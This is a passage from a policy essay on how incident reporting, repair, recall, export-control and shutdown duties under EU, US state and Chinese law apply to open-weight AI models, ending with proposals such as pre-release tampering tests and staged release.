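Reporting is the easiest duty for a publisher of weights to meet, because the publisher only has to pass on what it learns. Article 73 normally gives the provider of a high-risk system up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay".

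The Commission has published a form for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make developers less reluctant to report early.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* describes the bill as shortening this to 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

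All of these deadlines depend on what the developer knows. A host that reads its logs will find incidents and have to report them, while a publisher that makes little effort to learn of incidents will have fewer to report. A legislature could reduce this incentive not to look by setting a minimum level of monitoring, or by collecting reports from other people. The Illinois bill required the state's emergency management agency to set up a way for the public to report incidents too. Hospitals, police forces and companies that have been attacked are more likely than a publisher to see harm done with a downloaded model, though they may not know which model it was.

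Legal definitions can also exclude harm from open weights. Under California's law, one kind of incident is unauthorised access or changes to a model's weights that result in death or injury. If a publisher's licence lets everyone download and modify the weights, somebody who removes the model's refusals has probably done nothing unauthorised. The publisher might still have to report the incident under another part of the definition, which covers catastrophic harm, but a single death might not count.

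A quick repair can interfere with an investigation. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate a serious incident, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The developer of a hosted model should therefore save a copy of the model and its filters before patching them. A publisher of weights has less trouble preserving the evidence, because the original file remains available for anyone to examine.

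### Correcting faults

The European Commission's *Article 20* sets out the AI Act's main repair duty for high-risk systems. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. This duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

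Under Article 79, national authorities can also order a company to correct an AI system and give it no more than 15 working days to do so. The company must ensure that all the affected systems it has supplied in the EU are corrected. If it doesn't, the authorities can restrict or withdraw them.

A hiring company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can comply by retraining its copy or adding a filter, without the original publisher's help. It may have more freedom to make repairs than a company that rents access to a hosted model. This duty applies to the copies in one company's product, so it matters little that nobody can repair every copy.

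Compliance is harder if a publisher gives away a complete high-risk system for others to run. The publisher could release a corrected version, explain the fault and contact any users it can identify. These steps might satisfy the words "as appropriate" but not Article 79's requirement to correct every affected system. Regulators or courts would have to decide whether a publisher that had done everything possible was still in breach.

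China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, are more direct about retraining. A service that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, take measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules cover both open and closed models, but the rules apply to whoever offers a service to the public in China. A Chinese company that publishes weights must therefore fix its own chatbot, but this does not change the copies that people run privately.

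The US state laws do not create a similar general duty to repair a model. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, so a promise in the plan to patch serious bypasses can have legal force. A publisher of weights can leave out of its plan any promise it cannot keep. In Illinois, an independent auditor will also check whether large developers substantially comply with the law. The auditor will explain any failures and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

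#### Why supplying an update is not enough

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to repair products that customers already have. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities and supply free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Where appropriate, products must install these updates automatically by default, but users must be able to turn this off.

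It is unclear whether a file of weights on its own would count as a product under that law. Even if it did, the publisher could comply by offering a safer version that users were free to ignore.

Suppose 10,000 people run a model and 50 of them use it for crime. If every honest user installs an update that repairs the model's safeguards, 99.5% of copies are repaired, but the criminals can keep using the old version. For an ordinary security flaw, the same rate of installation would protect nearly everyone at risk. Regulators who judged a repair to an open-weight model by the share of copies updated could therefore think it had worked when it had done nothing to prevent misuse.

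An update duty could still be useful if hosts and product makers had to install the updates, because a regulator can find and fine those companies. It would then protect the public from misuse through their services, but not from misuse of private copies.

### Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the Commission's broadest power over general-purpose models. The Commission may request that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with a request up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

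Before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, it has to evaluate the model and find serious, well-supported grounds for concern. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending an alert. The Commission can talk to the developer before making a request, and it can make the developer's promises to address the risk legally binding. A host could promise to improve a filter by a certain date. A publisher could promise to delay its next release, remove downloads and fund further tests, but it could not credibly promise that a repair would reach every copy.

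The Act defines the recall and withdrawal of a *system*, but not the recall of a model. It defines both as "any measure aiming to" achieve a result. Withdrawal aims to stop further supply, and recall aims to get the system back, take it out of service or disable it. If the Commission reads Article 93 in the same way, a publisher could comply by deleting its download page, asking hosts to stop serving the model and urging users to delete their copies. Meta took some of these steps after the LLaMA leak, as did Microsoft with WizardLM-2, and people kept using both models.

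This reading is fair to the publisher, since punishing a company for failing to do the impossible would make no one safer. But it leaves the public with much less protection than the word "recall" suggests. The definition of recall also refers only to systems supplied to deployers, a term that excludes people using AI for personal purposes, so a recall could satisfy the definition even if no private user gave up a copy.

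The Act applies to foreign developers that put a model on the EU market. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, even if it publishes the weights. The Commission then has somebody to contact about a Chinese model, for example. However, the representative must resign if it believes the developer is breaking the rules, and it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe. The Commission could more easily put pressure on large cloud companies that serve the model in the EU, though Article 93 concerns the model's provider.

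Which authority enforces the rules can also depend on who builds the product. After the July 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises most products whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If thousands of companies build products on an open-weight model, national authorities will supervise most of them. One fault in the weights could therefore lead to many separate investigations, while the AI Office would mostly handle a fault in a developer's own chatbot.

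### The June 2026 export order

The US government used export controls instead of an AI safety law to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of such controls to regulate a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national within the country is a "deemed export", so such an order can cover an American company's foreign employees.

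Export law is difficult to apply to a hosted model because customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. The Commerce Department had advised that letting customers run software on a provider's servers was generally not an export of the software. The order's legal basis was therefore open to question, though Anthropic complied within hours.

The order also created work for Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company's internal tools or automated agents might send requests to Fable 5 without anyone choosing to, and that foreign employees might use the model indirectly. The firm advised companies to find and disable or redirect these connections. But every request had to reach servers run by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners, so Anthropic could have the model switched off even for customers that had missed some connections.

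The same order would have had much less effect on an open-weight model. US export rules generally do not cover published software and technology. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open-weight ones. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

Even a new law without that exception would have had little effect on copies already downloaded abroad. Export controls would be more effective before publication, when the developer holds the only copies and a government can require a licence to publish.

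### Shutting a model down

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have explicitly required developers to be able to promptly shut down any model that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Open-source developers feared that this would make it impossible to publish weights, because a developer cannot shut down other people's copies. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it so that the duty covered only models and modified versions under the developer's control.

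The amendment made the duty possible to meet, but it also let a publisher comply by shutting down its own servers while everyone else's copies kept running. For a widely downloaded model, that would have done very little in an emergency.

SB 1047 would not have required developers to shut down other people's copies of a model, but it would have required them to take reasonable care before release that neither the model nor versions other people derived from it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An altered copy would generally still have counted as derived from the original unless someone had fine-tuned it with a large amount of computation, at a cost of at least $10 million.

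Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown duty and instead requires developers to publish their plans and report incidents.

### Proposals for open-weight models

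Legislators could respond to these gaps in several ways, and some of the measures would work better together.

#### Stricter tests before release

A law could require developers to test a model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and forbid them to publish the weights if the tests showed the model was too dangerous. A legal duty can achieve the most before publication, while the developer can still change the model or decide not to release it. Casper and colleagues consider such tampering tests necessary for judging the real risks of open-weight models.

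A common rule would also stop the least careful company from setting the standard. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They add that Meta released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

The main objection is that a model could pass the test and still become dangerous later, as methods of altering it improve. Tests as thorough as OpenAI's would also cost more than a university or small company could afford. And a test required by one country would have little effect on a model published in another.

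The cost objection is weaker if the rule covers only the most capable models, whose developers have already spent heavily on training. Regulators could also require a safety margin, so that developers could not publish a model that barely passed its tests. Regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and few tests accurately predict what a model will help people do.

#### Duties on hosts and modifiers

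A law could require large cloud hosts to filter requests, ban abusive customers and install important updates. It could also require download sites to remove altered copies. SB 1047 would similarly have required cloud companies to be able to shut down very large customers' computing resources.

This approach would put duties on organisations that can carry them out, but a determined attacker could avoid them by using a private machine or a host in another country. Strict liability might also lead hosts to block legitimate security research or stop offering open-weight models. A reasonable compromise might be to require hosts to act when they know a customer is misusing a model, and to run basic filters for the most dangerous requests.

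The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under EU rules, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for the modification of one third of the computation used to train the original model. Someone who removes a model's refusals in ten minutes uses far less than that, even though the change may matter more for safety than months of harmless training.

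A legislature could instead regulate anyone who publishes a model after deliberately removing its safeguards. This would target the dangerous change directly, but many uploaders are anonymous and some have legitimate reasons for removing safeguards. A rule that covered accidental changes would be worse, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals without the user noticing. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for harm. They recommend more research on tracing where a model came from. Better tracing would help regulators act against companies and known uploaders, but much less against people who keep their copies private.

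#### Staged release

Casper and colleagues point out that hosting a model for some months before publishing the weights would give the developer time to change its safeguards or release plans. The EU's Code of Practice lists delaying the publication of weights as a possible safety measure. A law could require the delay for the most capable models and let a regulator extend it if serious problems appeared.

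During that time, every duty to monitor, correct or withdraw would work as it does for any hosted model. Defenders would also have more time to prepare. But researchers would have to wait for the weights, smaller companies would have to pay to run a service they might not want, and an early leak would end the trial. Staged release works best alongside tests of the model with its refusals removed, which a hosted trial cannot replace.

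#### Accepting the gap

Governments could rely on criminal law and better defences instead of adding duties that publishers cannot fully meet. The case for this is strong for models that give attackers little new help. Researchers and small companies benefit when they can study and change models without permission, and a ban in one country could simply move publication to another.

The size of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, and relied partly on evidence about open science and open-source software. They also warn that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. Criminal law can punish an attacker afterwards, but punishment would do little to remedy the harm from a biological attack.

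Accepting the gap makes much more sense for a model that can write ordinary scam emails than for one that could help a novice make a weapon. But a government that accepted it could not easily reverse that decision for models people had already downloaded. It could still fund disease surveillance, faster software updates and help for hospitals, which protect against misuse of any model, including those whose publishers would have ignored its laws.
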